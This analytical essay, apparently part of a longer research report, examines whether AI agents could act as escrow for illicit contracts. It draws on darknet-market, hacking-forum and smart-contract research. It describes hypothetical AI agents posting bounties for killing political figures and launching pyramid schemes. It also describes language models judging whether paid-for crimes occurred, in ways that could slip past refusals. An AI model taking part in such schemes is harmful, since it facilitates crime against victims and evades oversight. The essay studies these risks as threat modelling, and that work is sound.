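# Could autonomous AI agents become trusted escrow for illicit contracts?

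## What escrow does and what an AI escrow agent would be

In escrow, a third party holds a payment and releases it once agreed conditions are met. Strangers use it to buy houses, website names and ordinary goods from one another. People who deal in drugs, stolen data or inside information usually have even more trouble trusting each other, because no court will enforce an illicit contract (an agreement to do or supply something illegal). Both sides also have to trust whoever holds the money, without legal protection. The holder has normally been a person or a group of people. AI agents (programs that use language models to plan and take actions through tools) can now control money too, which raises the question of whether one could act as the escrow holder.

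### One sale, three jobs

A buyer who pays a stranger $1,200 for a used camera risks never receiving it, and a seller who ships first risks never being paid. *How general merchandise escrow works*, a help page from Escrow.com, describes the usual solution. After the two sides agree on terms, the buyer pays Escrow.com, which verifies the payment and tells the seller that it has the money. The seller then ships the camera with tracking details. The buyer has a set number of days to inspect the camera and accept or reject it, and Escrow.com pays the seller once the buyer accepts.

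That sale involves three jobs. Someone holds the money so that neither side can run off with it. Someone judges performance, which here means deciding whether the camera that arrived is the one the seller promised. And someone enforces the decision by sending the money to the buyer or the seller and making that transfer final.

Escrow.com holds and pays out the money but does very little judging of whether the terms of a sale were met. When a sale goes smoothly, the buyer makes that judgment by clicking accept. According to *Escrow.com Disputes*, a dispute begins when the buyer sends the goods back and the seller refuses the return. The two have 14 days to settle it themselves and another 14 to start proceedings, at their own expense, before an independent arbitrator such as the American Arbitration Association. If neither does, Escrow.com may cancel the deal and refund the buyer, minus its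 fee. California's escrow statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Financial Code section 17003*, has a third person hold the property until "the happening of a specified event or the performance of a prescribed condition", but that wording doesn't specify who decides whether the event happened.

Escrow can work in a limited way without a judge. Genovese, Loregian and Palombi (2021) model escrow mathematically, starting with a simple version in which the buyer locks the price in a vault. The money can go only to the seller, and only the buyer can release it. Neither gains by cheating, because a seller who ships nothing isn't paid and a buyer who refuses to release the money never gets it back. But if a camera arrives cracked, the buyer must either pay full price for it or lose the money anyway. Genovese and colleagues mention refinements, such as time limits after which the money can go back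 to the buyer, but a time limit doesn't establish whether the camera was cracked. Someone has to inspect it, and whoever does can make a false acceptance, which is paying a party who did not perform, or a false rejection, which is refusing to pay one who did.

### Why illicit contracts lack the legal version

Escrow.com describes itself as licensed and audited, and it sends disputes to arbitrators whose awards the courts will generally enforce. An illicit contract has none of these protections. The English rule goes back to *Holman v Johnson* (1775), where Lord Mansfield said that no court would "lend its aid" to someone whose claim rests on an immoral or illegal act. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Patel (Respondent) v Mirza (Appellant)* (2016) reviews later cases, including one from 1866 in which a coachbuilder could not recover the hire fee for a carriage from a prostitute because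 he had known she wanted it for her work. The Supreme Court gave two broad reasons for the rule: people should not profit from their own wrongdoing, and the law should not undermine itself by condoning what it forbids.

The rule is less strict than the maxim suggests. Lord Mansfield ruled for the seller, who had sold goods in Dunkirk knowing that the buyer meant to smuggle them into England but had taken no part in the smuggling. In the 2016 case, Mr Patel had paid Mr Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's shares with inside information. The information never came, nobody placed the bets, and Mr Mirza kept the money. All nine justices held that Mr Patel could have it back. The UK Supreme Court explained in its summary that such an order puts both sides where they would have been without the illegal arrangement.

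So a party to an illegal deal may be able to get a refund in England, though other legal systems may draw the line elsewhere. A refund provides much less than escrow, because it doesn't help a supplier who has done the illegal work and wants to be paid. The claimant also has to seek it in a public court, where Mr Patel had to explain an agreement that amounted to a conspiracy to commit insider dealing. A drug buyer seems unlikely to do the same over a missing parcel. Genovese and colleagues point out that neither side of such a trade will call the police, for fear of going to prison for something far more serious than the dispute.

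According to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026), criminals have reason to doubt one another, and having no recourse to the courts makes this worse. Some pay a guarantor, a person or service that holds funds and settles disputes between criminals. They sometimes do this through a guarantee marketplace, which provides guarantors for many traders at once. The traders must then trust the guarantor instead. The guarantor, or someone who compromises the guarantor, may take the money (theft risk), and using a guarantor may also reveal the traders to the police (exposure risk).

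### The technical parts

An AI agent receives a task in ordinary language. A language model interprets the task and plans the steps, and the agent's software carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a cryptocurrency wallet. Marino and Juels describe AgentKit, a toolkit from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents create wallets, transfer tokens and put their own programs on a blockchain.

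A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement, with no single one in charge. Money on a blockchain sits at an address, and moving it takes a signature made with that address's private key, which is a long secret number. Any person or software that has the key can spend the money. A wallet stores keys and signs with them. With a custodial wallet, a company keeps the keys and can therefore block a payment.

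Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies swing in price, which makes them awkward to hold in escrow for two weeks. Stablecoins are tokens pegged to a currency, usually the dollar, but they have a central issuer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, points out that Circle and Tether, which issue the best-known stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests.

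A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out by fixed rules. Payne and Millspaugh write in *Decrypting Crypto* that its purpose is to remove the need for a trusted third party. They also warn that a smart contract is not legally binding unless the parties tie it to a real-world agreement. This limit doesn't matter to the parties to an illicit contract, because their agreement could not be legally binding anyway.

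A smart contract has no direct access to information outside its blockchain. Genovese and colleagues describe escrow as splitting a payment into two steps, locking and releasing the money, with delivery in between. Anyone can check both steps on the blockchain, but not the delivery. An oracle, a service that supplies a smart contract with information about outside events, partly fills this gap. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can confirm where information came from, but not whether it is true. If a weather site wrongly reports rain in New York, the oracle will pass on the false report.

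The last part is the trusted execution environment, or TEE. An agent has to run on somebody's computer, and the owner can ordinarily read everything on it, including the agent's keys. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to keep a program and its keys hidden from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, which is signed evidence of which program it is running, so that people elsewhere can check that it is the one they agreed to. Researchers have broken TEEs in several ways, so these protections can fail.

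### What counts as an AI escrow agent

An AI escrow agent is an AI agent that decides, without a person's approval, whether to release escrowed money to one side of a deal or refund it to the other. This makes it the evaluator, whether it holds the keys itself or a smart contract holds the money and follows its verdict.

Lawful designs like this already exist. The developer documentation of Arc, a blockchain project, includes a sample application for freelance work. A client and a freelancer agree on criteria, a deadline and a price in USDC, Circle's stablecoin. The client pays into a smart contract, the freelancer uploads the work, and an OpenAI vision model compares it with the criteria. The contract then pays the freelancer or refunds the client, depending on the result. The sample makes only one call to a vision model, so it is barely an agent. A fuller version would ask for missing evidence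 and hear both sides. The developer also controls the sample's wallets, so a human operator is still involved even though the model judges the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft technical standard for commerce between agents, includes the judge's role in its rules. A client funds a job, a provider submits work, and only an evaluator, which could be an AI, may mark the job completed.

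Several neighbouring arrangements fall outside the definition:

- **A human guarantor who uses AI.** The guarantor might have a model read the messages and draft a ruling. If the guarantor keeps the keys and makes the decision, the traders are still trusting a person, who can steal from them and whom the police can arrest.
- **A fixed smart contract.** A program that pays out when a date passes, or when a price from an oracle crosses a threshold, holds and enforces without judging anything. A criminal smart contract, meaning one that pays for a crime, comes within the definition only if an AI agent supplies the verdict.
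- **An AI that commissions crimes.** Marino and Juels imagine an agent with orders to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, which bets on the deaths of political figures and then posts a bounty for killing them. That agent is a party to the deal, with a stake in the outcome. An escrow agent sits between two other parties and should have no stake beyond its fee.

The definition is harder to apply when the AI only advises and a human releases the money. Arbitova's *The arbiter* describes the dispute process for a small lawful escrow project, in which an AI reviewer reads the evidence and proposes how to split the funds, with a confidence score. If the score is below 0.85, the case goes to a human reviewer before any money moves. In those cases the human is the evaluator and the AI is an assistant. If a service paid out automatically above such a threshold, it would be an AI escrow agent for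 its easy cases and a human guarantor for its hard ones. If a human approved every proposal without reading it, the AI would in effect be deciding. But the human could still refuse, take the money, or talk to the police, and those are the dangers the traders care about. It seems better to leave this arrangement outside the definition, even though its errors would be the AI's errors.

The other borderline case is an agent that has not been told the deal is illegal, because the parties have given it only the conditions for releasing the money. This still counts as escrow for illicit contracts, since the agent holds the money, judges whether the conditions are met and enforces the result just as it would if it had been told. The missing information matters for other questions, such as whether a model would refuse the work and who is legally responsible for it. It also limits the agent, which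 can confirm that a parcel arrived but can hardly judge whether the contents match a description it has never been given.

### The argument in six premises

The case for expecting AI agents to become trusted escrow for illicit contracts runs as follows.

1. **The lack of a trusted third party holds back illicit trade.** There are deals that criminals would make, or make more often, if they had someone reliable to hold the money.
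2. **An AI agent can hold funds and enforce terms.** It can keep control of the money for as long as the deal lasts and send it where the verdict directs.
3. **An AI agent can judge performance.** Its rates of false acceptance and false rejection are low enough for the traders to live with, including when one of them is lying to it.
4. **Criminals would have reason to trust it.** They could satisfy themselves that both theft risk and exposure risk are tolerable.
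5. **It would beat existing guarantors.** Traders who already have a guarantor would gain enough in cost, safety or fairness to switch.
6. **Available controls would not stop it.** Model refusals, blocks on wallets and stablecoins, monitoring and prosecution would all leave enough room for the service to keep running.

How many of these conditions must hold depends on the claim. An agent could settle a single illegal deal if it can hold the money and judge the outcome, two traders accept the risk, and no control happens to catch them. For AI escrow to become a regular institution of illicit trade, all six conditions must hold for the same kind of deal. For example, strong demand for escrow among drug buyers doesn't help an agent that judges stolen data well but drug deliveries badly.

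Multiplying a separate probability for each premise would also be wrong, because the premises affect one another. A company's power to freeze the agent's wallet is a control, but it also gives criminals a reason to keep their money elsewhere. Removing the operator's access to the keys reduces the risk of theft, but leaves nobody able to step in when the agent is about to pay the wrong side.

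## Who already acts as the trusted third party in illicit trade

Drug markets, hacking forums and money launderers have all found people to hold the money, and some of them have handled billions of dollars. Premise 1, that the lack of a trusted third party holds back illicit trade, is therefore wrong if taken literally. A weaker version could still be true if the existing third parties are so risky, expensive or choosy that many deals go ahead without one or never happen.

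### Crime without courts

*The Sicilian Mafia* (Gambetta, 1993) treats the mafia as an industry that sells private protection. Where people don't trust one another, it sells them a guarantee that a deal will go through safely. It reluctantly shares this market with smaller groups. *The Social Order of the Underworld* (Skarbek, 2014) makes a related argument about American prison gangs. Prisoners once relied on an informal code, which worked while there were few enough of them to know each other's reputations. As the prisons filled up, gangs replaced the code, partly by answering for their members' debts.

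Peter Reuter was more sceptical about how much organisation crime can support. His 1985 National Institute of Justice essay, *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, builds on an earlier study of illegal lotteries, bookmaking and loansharking in New York. The study found many small, often short-lived businesses in these markets, rather than the Mafia control described in popular accounts. Reuter writes that when a product is illegal, courts won't enforce contracts, the police can seize assets, and everyone involved risks prison. The threat of arrest makes information dangerous, because the police will often let a minor figure go free in return for evidence against a more important one. An illegal business therefore has good reason to stay small and limit who knows about it.

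That reasoning counts against third parties, because a guarantor is one more person who knows about the deal, and a guarantor with hundreds of clients is an important figure worth informing on. Reuter makes a similar point about the Mafia, whose reputation for violence could help it settle other people's disputes but also made it a target for the police. He thinks violence or threats may be the only way to settle some disputes in illegal markets.

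The economist Thomas Schelling saw some advantages in large criminal organisations. In *Crime and Economics*, he gives the example of a lone hijacker who kills a truck driver to get rid of a witness and brings a police response that hurts other criminals. A monopoly would suffer more of that response itself, so it might discipline the hijacker. The same reasoning suggests that a large guarantor would take some care to protect its reputation. But *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?* (Schelling, 1976) also defines organised crime as a monopoly maintained through extortion, and a guarantor strong enough to make two criminals keep a bargain is probably strong enough to rob them both.

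Together, these accounts suggest that somebody will usually offer to guarantee illegal deals, but that fear of the police will keep the guarantors small. The internet has weakened that limit on their size. Reuter's bookmakers couldn't advertise without helping the police find them, and a bettor might not know which bank stood behind the retailer who took the bet. An online market can advertise worldwide under an invented name.

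### Drug markets with escrow built in

Darknet markets are websites that sell mostly drugs, take payment in cryptocurrency, and can be reached only through the anonymity network Tor. The two largest in 2014 and early 2015, Agora and Evolution, both offered escrow. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (Janetos and Tilly, 2017) describes Agora's escrow, which worked much like Escrow.com's. The market held the buyer's bitcoin until the buyer confirmed that the drugs had arrived. If the buyer did nothing, the market automatically paid the seller after several weeks. An unhappy buyer could contest the sale and ask the market to mediate, though Janetos and Tilly believe this was rare.

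Some sellers refused escrow and made buyers release the money before the drugs arrived. Those buyers relied on the seller's reputation, which the markets recorded much as Amazon and eBay do. This matters for premise 1, because a good enough rating system could do much of what a third party does.

Janetos and Tilly collected 572,266 reviews of 1,482 Agora sellers. Among established sellers, those with high ratings charged about 20% more than those with low ones. Among new sellers, ratings made no difference to price, presumably because buyers learn very little from a handful of reviews. They then built a simplified model of the cannabis sellers, in which each seller is permanently good or bad and decides only when to quit. In the model, a drop in rating from 5.0 to 4.99 costs a good new seller about 2% of expected future profits, and a bad one 11%. When they removed ratings from the model,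 the market collapsed, with sellers leaving as soon as they could. This is decent evidence that ratings mattered, but it doesn't show how the real market would have done with ratings and no escrow.

A more direct test came in March 2015, when Evolution disappeared and sellers who moved to Agora had to start again without a rating. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) tracked these sellers through the public encryption keys they used on both sites. The sellers' prices fell by up to 9% on average and took about three months to recover, which is also how long a new seller needed to build a high rating. The average seller lost about $4,800 in revenue. The paper puts the value of being a recognisably good seller at $1,650 a week. Simpler methods give much smaller estimates, even on the same data, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

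Even so, a seller with $1,650 a week to lose has a strong reason to mail the drugs, whoever holds the money. An AI escrow agent would therefore compete with ratings as well as human guarantors, and would be most useful to people who have no rating or don't expect to trade again.

### Guarantors on hacking forums

Hacking forums rely more heavily on named individuals. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) examined 491 discussion threads from 2020 to 2025 on exploit.in, a large Russian-language forum. The threads were about crypters, tools that disguise malicious software from antivirus programs. The forum's norm is to trade "strictly through guarantor", and buyers treat a seller's willingness to do so as a sign of good faith.

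The forum's moderators back this up by closing the threads of sellers who break the rules. To reopen a thread, the seller has to put down a deposit, which Jeannot and colleagues mostly put at $500 to $1,500 but also at $1,000 to $1,800. Because the deposit is the seller's money, it gives the buyer some protection against a dishonest seller but none against a dishonest guarantor.

Jeannot and colleagues argue that without these arrangements the market would stay fragmented and vulnerable to exit scams, in which an operator disappears with the money it holds for its users. If they are right, third parties expand illicit trade, as premise 1 requires. Developers can sell to criminals they have never met, and everyone can specialise. Some employers offered to put the first month's salary of a full-time developer into escrow. But this is an interpretation of forum posts, in which the researchers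 could see advertised prices and complaints but could not check how many sales took place or how they went.

Fraud also remains common despite the guarantors. Experienced members of exploit.in believe that most crypter sellers are scammers or do poor work. The most exposed buyers are those Jeannot and colleagues call one-shot buyers, who want a single job done for $100 to $1,000 and have no lasting relationship with a seller. One buyer complained publicly that a seller had ignored the forum's escrow service. Perhaps escrow is too slow or expensive for small jobs, or perhaps guarantors struggle to tell good work from bad. Either explanation would leave room for a cheap and competent AI, but if the work is hard to judge, the AI's job would be harder too.

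The administrator of XSS, another Russian-language forum with more than 50,000 members, acted as its trusted third party. He guaranteed transactions and arbitrated disputes, according to The Hacker News' *Europol Arrests XSS Forum Admin in Kyiv* (2025). *Cybercrime hotspot XSS*, from heise online, describes a separate section of the forum for this work. Investigators believe that he had been active in cybercrime for nearly two decades and had made about €7 million from advertising and facilitation fees. They give no breakdown, so he may have earned far less from escrow alone.

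### Guarantee marketplaces

The largest third parties operate in Chinese on the messaging app Telegram. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* explains how they work. A vendor registers with the marketplace and pays a security deposit, often thousands of dollars for cybercrime services and tens of thousands or more for money laundering. When a customer agrees to a deal, the customer, the vendor and a marketplace administrator join a shared chat room. The money goes into escrow and the vendor provides the service. If the two sides disagree, the administrator pays the vendor or refunds the customer, and can use the vendor's deposit to compensate the customer.

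The vendors sell money laundering services, stolen personal data, fake investment websites and tools for making deepfakes. The blockchain analysis company Elliptic estimated that two of these marketplaces, Tudou and Xinbi, were together enabling close to $2 billion of such business a month in January 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Telegram Hosting World’s Largest Darknet Market*.

Other totals vary a good deal. The table below combines TRM Labs' figures with earlier ones from Elliptic, which Lawfare reported in 2025, and those in *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* (2026), Tom Robinson's commentary for the British security think tank RUSI.

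| Marketplace | Amount | What the amount covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huione | at least $24 billion | Payments received by vendors, 2021 to January 2025 | Lawfare |
| Huione | at least $31 billion | All transactions from 2021 until it closed in 2025 | RUSI |
| Tudou | $14.6 billion | Transactions before it closed in early 2026 | RUSI |
| Xinbi | at least $8.4 billion | Payments received by vendors, 2022 to 2025 | Lawfare |
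| Xinbi | $8.9 billion | Money received by its wallets, to early 2026 | TRM Labs |
| Xinbi | $17.9 billion | Total volume through its wallets, to early 2026 | TRM Labs |
| Xinbi | $21 billion | All transactions to date in 2026 | RUSI |

None of these amounts measures proven criminal proceeds. TRM Labs' total for Xinbi is almost exactly double what Xinbi's wallets received, so it apparently counts each dollar once on the way in and again on the way out. Laundering also inflates the totals. If a launderer charges 10% to clean $100,000, the customer pays $10,000 for the service, but the whole $100,000 appears on the blockchain. It may appear again if it passes through another vendor.

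Not every user is necessarily a scammer either. Telegram has defended tolerating these marketplaces by arguing that they help Chinese people get money past their government's capital controls. Moving savings abroad this way may well be illegal in China, but the savings needn't come from crime. Robinson, in the RUSI commentary, rejects this defence and says that Xinbi is almost entirely dedicated to enabling online scams. The vendors' advertisements support him, and Telegram has an obvious interest in keeping half a million users. However, the advertisements can't show what share of the payments went on the things advertised.

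The totals also don't measure how much money administrators held until delivery, because some customers may simply pay a vendor and count on the deposit if something goes wrong. But the marketplaces are so large that, even if only a small share of the money was held this way, many criminals have found a third party they trust enough to use. A tenth of Huione's transactions would be $3.1 billion, while the whole of Silk Road, the first big darknet market, came to $216 million by Robinson's figures, and its successor AlphaBay to about $1 billion.

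### How the third parties fail

Evolution had a reputation for stability and professionalism, but in mid-March 2015 it stopped letting users withdraw their bitcoin and blamed technical difficulties. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that traders took two or three days to start realising what was happening, and within a week the site was gone. Its administrators had taken around 130,000 bitcoins, then worth about $34 million, including the money in escrow. Agora gave users their money back when it closed that August over security concerns.

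Stealing deposits can be more profitable than running an honest escrow. Suppose a market charges a 5% fee and holds each payment for two weeks. At any moment it holds two weeks of turnover, which equals 40 weeks of fees. An operator who expects the police to shut the site before then would make more by stealing the money now, ignoring running costs and the risk of revenge. That expectation would often be reasonable. Eschenbaum and Liebert cite a study of 88 darknet platforms between 2011 and 2015, most of which were tiny and very short-lived. Only the few large ones lasted a year or more. Police pressure on these markets may therefore increase the risk of theft even for users the police never find.

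An administrator's arrest can also cost users their money. After police detained XSS's suspected administrator in Kyiv in July 2025, the forum reopened at a new address. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that members found their balances at zero, that the trusted moderators had been dismissed without explanation, and that the new administrator wanted a new deposit from anyone who registered. The police, meanwhile, had several years of members' private messages, and contact lists from a messaging server many of them used. "The myth of the 'trusted person' is shattered," one member wrote on exploit.in. Even members who had never had a dispute were exposed.

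Users also have trouble knowing who runs the service, and suspicion of infiltration can damage a guarantor's business even when it is unfounded. When exploit.in's administrator announced in 2018 that the forum was for sale, members speculated that the buyer was a front for the Russian or Ukrainian government. Krebs on Security says no evidence supported this, but the members couldn't rule it out, and police have secretly run such services elsewhere. Most former members of XSS seem to have kept away from the relaunched forum for similar reasons.

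Biased rulings are harder to document. Marketplaces have an incentive to favor vendors, because they earn money from vendors who stay for years and may never hear from a particular customer again. TRM Labs adds that guarantee marketplaces use their position to build and control networks of money mules, people who move cash for launderers, so an administrator might be judging a dispute in which the marketplace has an interest. Mafia enforcers present a similar problem. *From Wild West to the Godfather*, an economic model of protection markets, observes that individual members exploit their reputation to run other, mostly illegal, businesses. These incentives don't prove that anyone ruled unfairly. Janetos and Tilly saw no mediated disputes in their Agora data, so even that large collection of reviews can't show how fairly the market ruled.

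### Which deals still lack a third party

Nobody can count the deals that criminals would have made if they had trusted each other more, so premise 1 is hard to test and any list of such deals involves some guesswork.

AI escrow is most plausible for small deals between strangers, where neither side has much future business to protect. One-time buyers on exploit.in get cheated more than others, even though a guarantor is available. A human has to read the messages and hear both sides whether the job is worth $100 or $10,000, so the smallest disputes may not be worth anyone's time.

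Guarantors may also be unwilling to handle violent crimes. A guarantor who makes a good living from stolen data has little reason to risk that business on one assault, given the police attention that would follow. Schelling expected a criminal monopoly to show the same concern for its wider business. The evidence that would prove the job was done could also convict everybody who handled it, including the guarantor. Still, a willing guarantor might not lead to many more violent crimes, because people who want to commission one may be held back mainly by conscience, fear of prison, or the difficulty of finding anyone to do it.

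Some deals go without a guarantor because the guarantor would learn too much. In Mr Patel's deal with Mr Mirza, for example, a third party who knew enough to judge whether the inside information was genuine could have bet on the bank's shares too, or threatened to report both men. A guarantor for a bribe would pose a similar problem. Traders in such deals may need a third party who can judge the deal and then forget what they learned.

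Many criminals don't need escrow because they already know each other. Regular buyers on exploit.in, who need their malware disguised again every few days, protect themselves through long relationships with particular sellers. Family ties can give the same protection offline. Even a very trustworthy AI agent would add little in these cases.

### What a third party is worth to a buyer

Escrow is worth having when a buyer doesn't trust a seller enough to pay in advance. For example, a buyer might value some illegal goods at $150, and the seller might want $100 up front. If the seller delivers with probability *q*, the buyer's expected gain is 150*q* − 100, so paying makes sense only if *q* is above two thirds. With a stranger who is as likely to cheat as to deliver, the buyer would lose $25 on average and so wouldn't make the deal.

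Now suppose a guarantor charges the buyer $5. The seller always delivers, since that is the only way to get paid, and the guarantor never makes a wrong ruling, but there is a 5% chance that the guarantor steals the money before the seller ships anything. The buyer pays $105 every time and receives goods worth $150 in 95% of cases, for an expected gain of 0.95 × 150 − 105, or $37.50.

The buyer then has to subtract the expected cost of exposure, *E*. This is the extra chance of getting caught because of the guarantor, multiplied by how bad getting caught would be. For goods worth *v*, a price *p*, a fee *f* and a theft risk *t*, the whole expression is:

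expected gain = (1 − *t*)*v* − *p* − *f* − *E*

If *E* is small, escrow turns a deal that wouldn't have happened into a good one, which is what premise 1 needs. The buyer could put up with a theft risk of almost 30% before the gain disappeared. That may be part of the reason why people went on using darknet markets after Evolution. (If the guarantor vanishes after the goods have shipped, the seller bears the loss instead, so sellers have their own reasons to worry.)

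Even with no exposure cost, the buyer does better paying the seller directly than using escrow once *q* passes about 92%. This fits the behaviour of the darknet sellers who insisted on early payment, although some of them surely did so because they planned to cheat.

Small deals look much worse. If the goods are worth $30 to the buyer and cost the seller $20, and the guarantor still needs a $5 fee to make the work worthwhile, the expected gain falls to $3.50 before any exposure cost. Cutting the fee to 50 cents would raise the gain to $8. An AI agent that could judge disputes for a few cents might therefore make possible trades that human guarantors consider too small to handle.

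The risk of exposure can outweigh everything else. Suppose the buyer of the $150 goods would give $50,000 to avoid being caught. An extra 0.075% chance of being caught, or about 1 in 1,333, would cancel out the $37.50. A drug user who expects only a warning may barely notice such a risk, while someone commissioning a serious crime might refuse to involve any third party.

In the model, an AI could also offer only a limited benefit to people who already have a guarantor. Removing the fee and the theft risk completely would raise the buyer's gain from $37.50 to $50. An extra $12.50 on a $100 purchase is attractive, but an untested AI might bring new risks that cancel it out, such as wrong rulings, which the model has so far assumed don't happen. The bigger opportunity is with people who have no acceptable guarantor and would otherwise make no deal.

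Premise 1 therefore looks true for small deals between strangers, and possibly for crimes that human guarantors refuse to handle, but weak for most of the illicit trade that already exists online. To attract that trade, an AI agent would have to be clearly harder to corrupt than a person who could take $34 million. It would also have to reduce its clients' exposure to the police. It has one advantage there, since it has no prison sentence to reduce by informing on them, but its records could still give the police as much information as the XSS messages did.

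## Criminal smart contracts and what AI adds to them

The idea of replacing the human guarantor predates AI agents. In 1988 the physicist Timothy May predicted that anonymous computerised markets would allow trade in assassination and extortion. According to Wendy Grossman's netwars review, *The Oracle*, May's vision mainly lacked a payment system. Bitcoin provided one twenty years later. Ethereum, a blockchain built to run smart contracts, launched in July 2015 and made it possible to automate the payment.

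### The Ring of Gyges

Three computer scientists, Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi, saw the criminal potential of smart contracts almost at once. They named their paper *The Ring of Gyges* after the ring in Plato's *Republic* that makes its wearer invisible. The paper was in the news by August 2015, and they presented it at a computer security conference in 2016. In an interview in Complex Events' *Bitcoin’s Dark Side Could Get Darker* (2015), Juels called smart contracts in some ways "the perfect vehicle for criminal acts", because their purpose is to create trust where it is hard to come by.

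*The Ring of Gyges* introduced the term criminal smart contract. In the abstract of an MIT talk with the same title, Juels (2016) named three kinds of crime that people could use such contracts to pay for: leaking confidential information, stealing cryptographic keys, and physical crimes such as murder, arson and terrorism. A blog summary of the paper, also called *The ring of Gyges* (2017), gives unreleased films, trade secrets and source code as examples of what an insider might leak.

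The authors wanted these contracts to be what they called commission-fair, meaning that either the crime happens and the criminal gets the agreed payment, or neither happens. *Bet and Attack* (Motaqy, Almashaqbeh and colleagues, 2020) describes this in terms of cheating. The sponsor can't avoid paying for completed work, and nobody can collect for work they haven't done. A commission-fair contract therefore makes no false rejections or false acceptances, which is more than anyone could expect of a human guarantor.

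Simple contracts fall short of this in ways that are easy to miss. Someone selling a leaked film could hold it back until the official release, when the leak is worthless, and still collect the money. If a contract offers a reward for the secret key that a company uses to vouch for websites, the company could cancel the key, making it useless, then hand it in and collect the reward. Juels and his co-authors proposed fixes for both problems, though according to the blog summary, the second may not work completely.

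They also estimated how close each kind of contract was to working. In a passage quoted by Brave New Coin's *Bitcoin and Criminal Smart Contracts*, they wrote that contracts for leaks could run efficiently on Ethereum and were "imminent possibilities". Contracts for key theft needed a modest addition already proposed for Ethereum, and their experiments suggested that the cryptography was within reach. Contracts for physical crimes would need better oracles.

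Motaqy and colleagues found that later research on criminal smart contracts had concentrated on bribing miners, the people whose computers keep a blockchain running. In those schemes, cryptography can usually prove that the miners did what the briber wanted. Very little of the work dealt with crimes outside the blockchain, where proof is much harder to get. *Randomness invalidates criminal smart contracts* (2018) concluded from simulations that such contracts are "not always as powerful as expected".

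### The red balloon

A contract that pays for a physical crime has to establish whether the crime happened and who did it. News reports might confirm the crime, but anyone can read them and claim the reward. The 2016 paper proposed a calling card, a detail of the crime that only the person planning it should know in advance.

Allen and colleagues explain the idea with a prank. Somebody sets up a contract that offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument. A vandal plans to attach a giant red balloon to the monument, and first submits the words "red balloon" to the contract in a sealed form that nobody else can read and the vandal can't change. Once the balloon is in the news, the vandal unseals the words. The contract pays the reward because the words match the reports and were submitted before the vandalism.

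A calling card only proves that someone knew about the crime beforehand, and a friend who overheard the plan could have submitted the same words. The detail also has to be hard to guess, so a broken window, for example, would prove very little. The method also depends on publicity. News sites would report a balloon on the Washington Monument within the hour, but no journalist will report the delivery of a parcel of cannabis.

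Calling cards therefore suit dramatic public crimes, including the violent ones that human guarantors may refuse to handle. They are of little use for the drug and data sales that make up much of the existing demand for escrow.

### What a language model supplies

Fixed code can hold the balloon contract's reward, keep the sealed words and send the payment. But it can't read a news article and decide whether the article describes a red balloon on the monument.

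A programmer could have a smart contract search the news for the words "red balloon" and "Washington Monument". The contract would then pay out over a story about a child who lost a red balloon near the Washington Monument, but not over a story about a "huge crimson inflatable" tied to the top of the monument. The contract in Juels's novel *The Oracle* (2024) uses this kind of search. It offers $10,000 for killing an archaeology professor and checks news sources for words that a death announcement would probably contain. That is close to the easiest possible case, because newspapers report deaths in fairly standard language.

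Allen and colleagues consider a language model one of the most promising ways to fill this gap. The contract would use an oracle to query the model, which would act as evaluator and check whether "red balloon" appears in recent reports of vandalism at the monument. If it did, the contract would pay.

They also describe cases that need no calling card, because the oracle can confirm that the evidence came from a particular private source, such as a company's internal website. A model could then price stolen business documents or assess how effective a harassment campaign had been. These are questions of degree, which fixed rules handle badly and which are common in ordinary illicit trade. The buyers on exploit.in who complain about bad crypters, for instance, are disputing whether the work is good enough. If models can answer such questions accurately, they could be useful well beyond the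 dramatic crimes that the 2016 paper discussed.

The model might refuse to answer, a safeguard Allen and colleagues recommend. But a question about a red balloon seems innocent unless the model can also see the contract the question comes from.

### Autonomy, anonymity and automaticity

Marino and Juels consider a different arrangement, in which an AI agent uses its own cryptocurrency to do harm. They argue that such an agent is dangerous in ways that an agent with an ordinary bank account is not. Their main example is an agent that is told to increase its holdings and does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They describe autonomy, anonymity and automaticity as three "vectors" of harm.

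Autonomy means the agent may be impossible to stop. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a transfer, but nobody has that power over a blockchain as a whole. The pyramid scheme could keep attracting victims even after someone shut down the agent that wrote it. Anonymity means investigators may be unable to connect the scheme to a particular agent, or even to tell whether an agent or a person is behind it. Automaticity means a smart contract pays without anyone having to trust the agent, so the agent can more easily find suppliers and accomplices.

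Automaticity is the property most relevant to escrow, because escrow offers a seller payment that doesn't depend on the buyer's honesty. But Marino and Juels add that payment is automatic only if the contract can ascertain that the terms have been met. Ethereum has offered automatic payment since 2015, so AI's contribution is a much wider range of terms that a contract could check.

Autonomy matters to escrow as well, but it has drawbacks for the traders. Members of XSS found their balances at zero after police detained the forum's suspected administrator, and an escrow service with no administrator to arrest could avoid that. But traders would have nobody to appeal to after a wrong verdict. A guarantee marketplace that pays the wrong side can still compensate the customer from the vendor's deposit, while an autonomous agent could do this only if someone had planned for it.

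Anonymity seems the least important of the three here. Darknet traders already use false names without AI. A guarantor's anonymity is mostly a drawback for clients, who want to know that the person holding their money has behaved well for years. An escrow agent from an unknown source would have to win their trust in some other way.

Marino and Juels also overstate how free these agents would be. They write that blockchain accounts can never be frozen, but elsewhere in the paper they note that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. They concede that exchanges can often identify people who cash out, and that Ethereum has rolled back its records at least once. They still think the danger is serious enough to need guardrails such as spending limits and kill switches. The guarantee marketplaces run largely on stablecoins, so an AI agent competing for their customers would probably have to hold funds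 that the issuer can freeze.

### Looking for a real case

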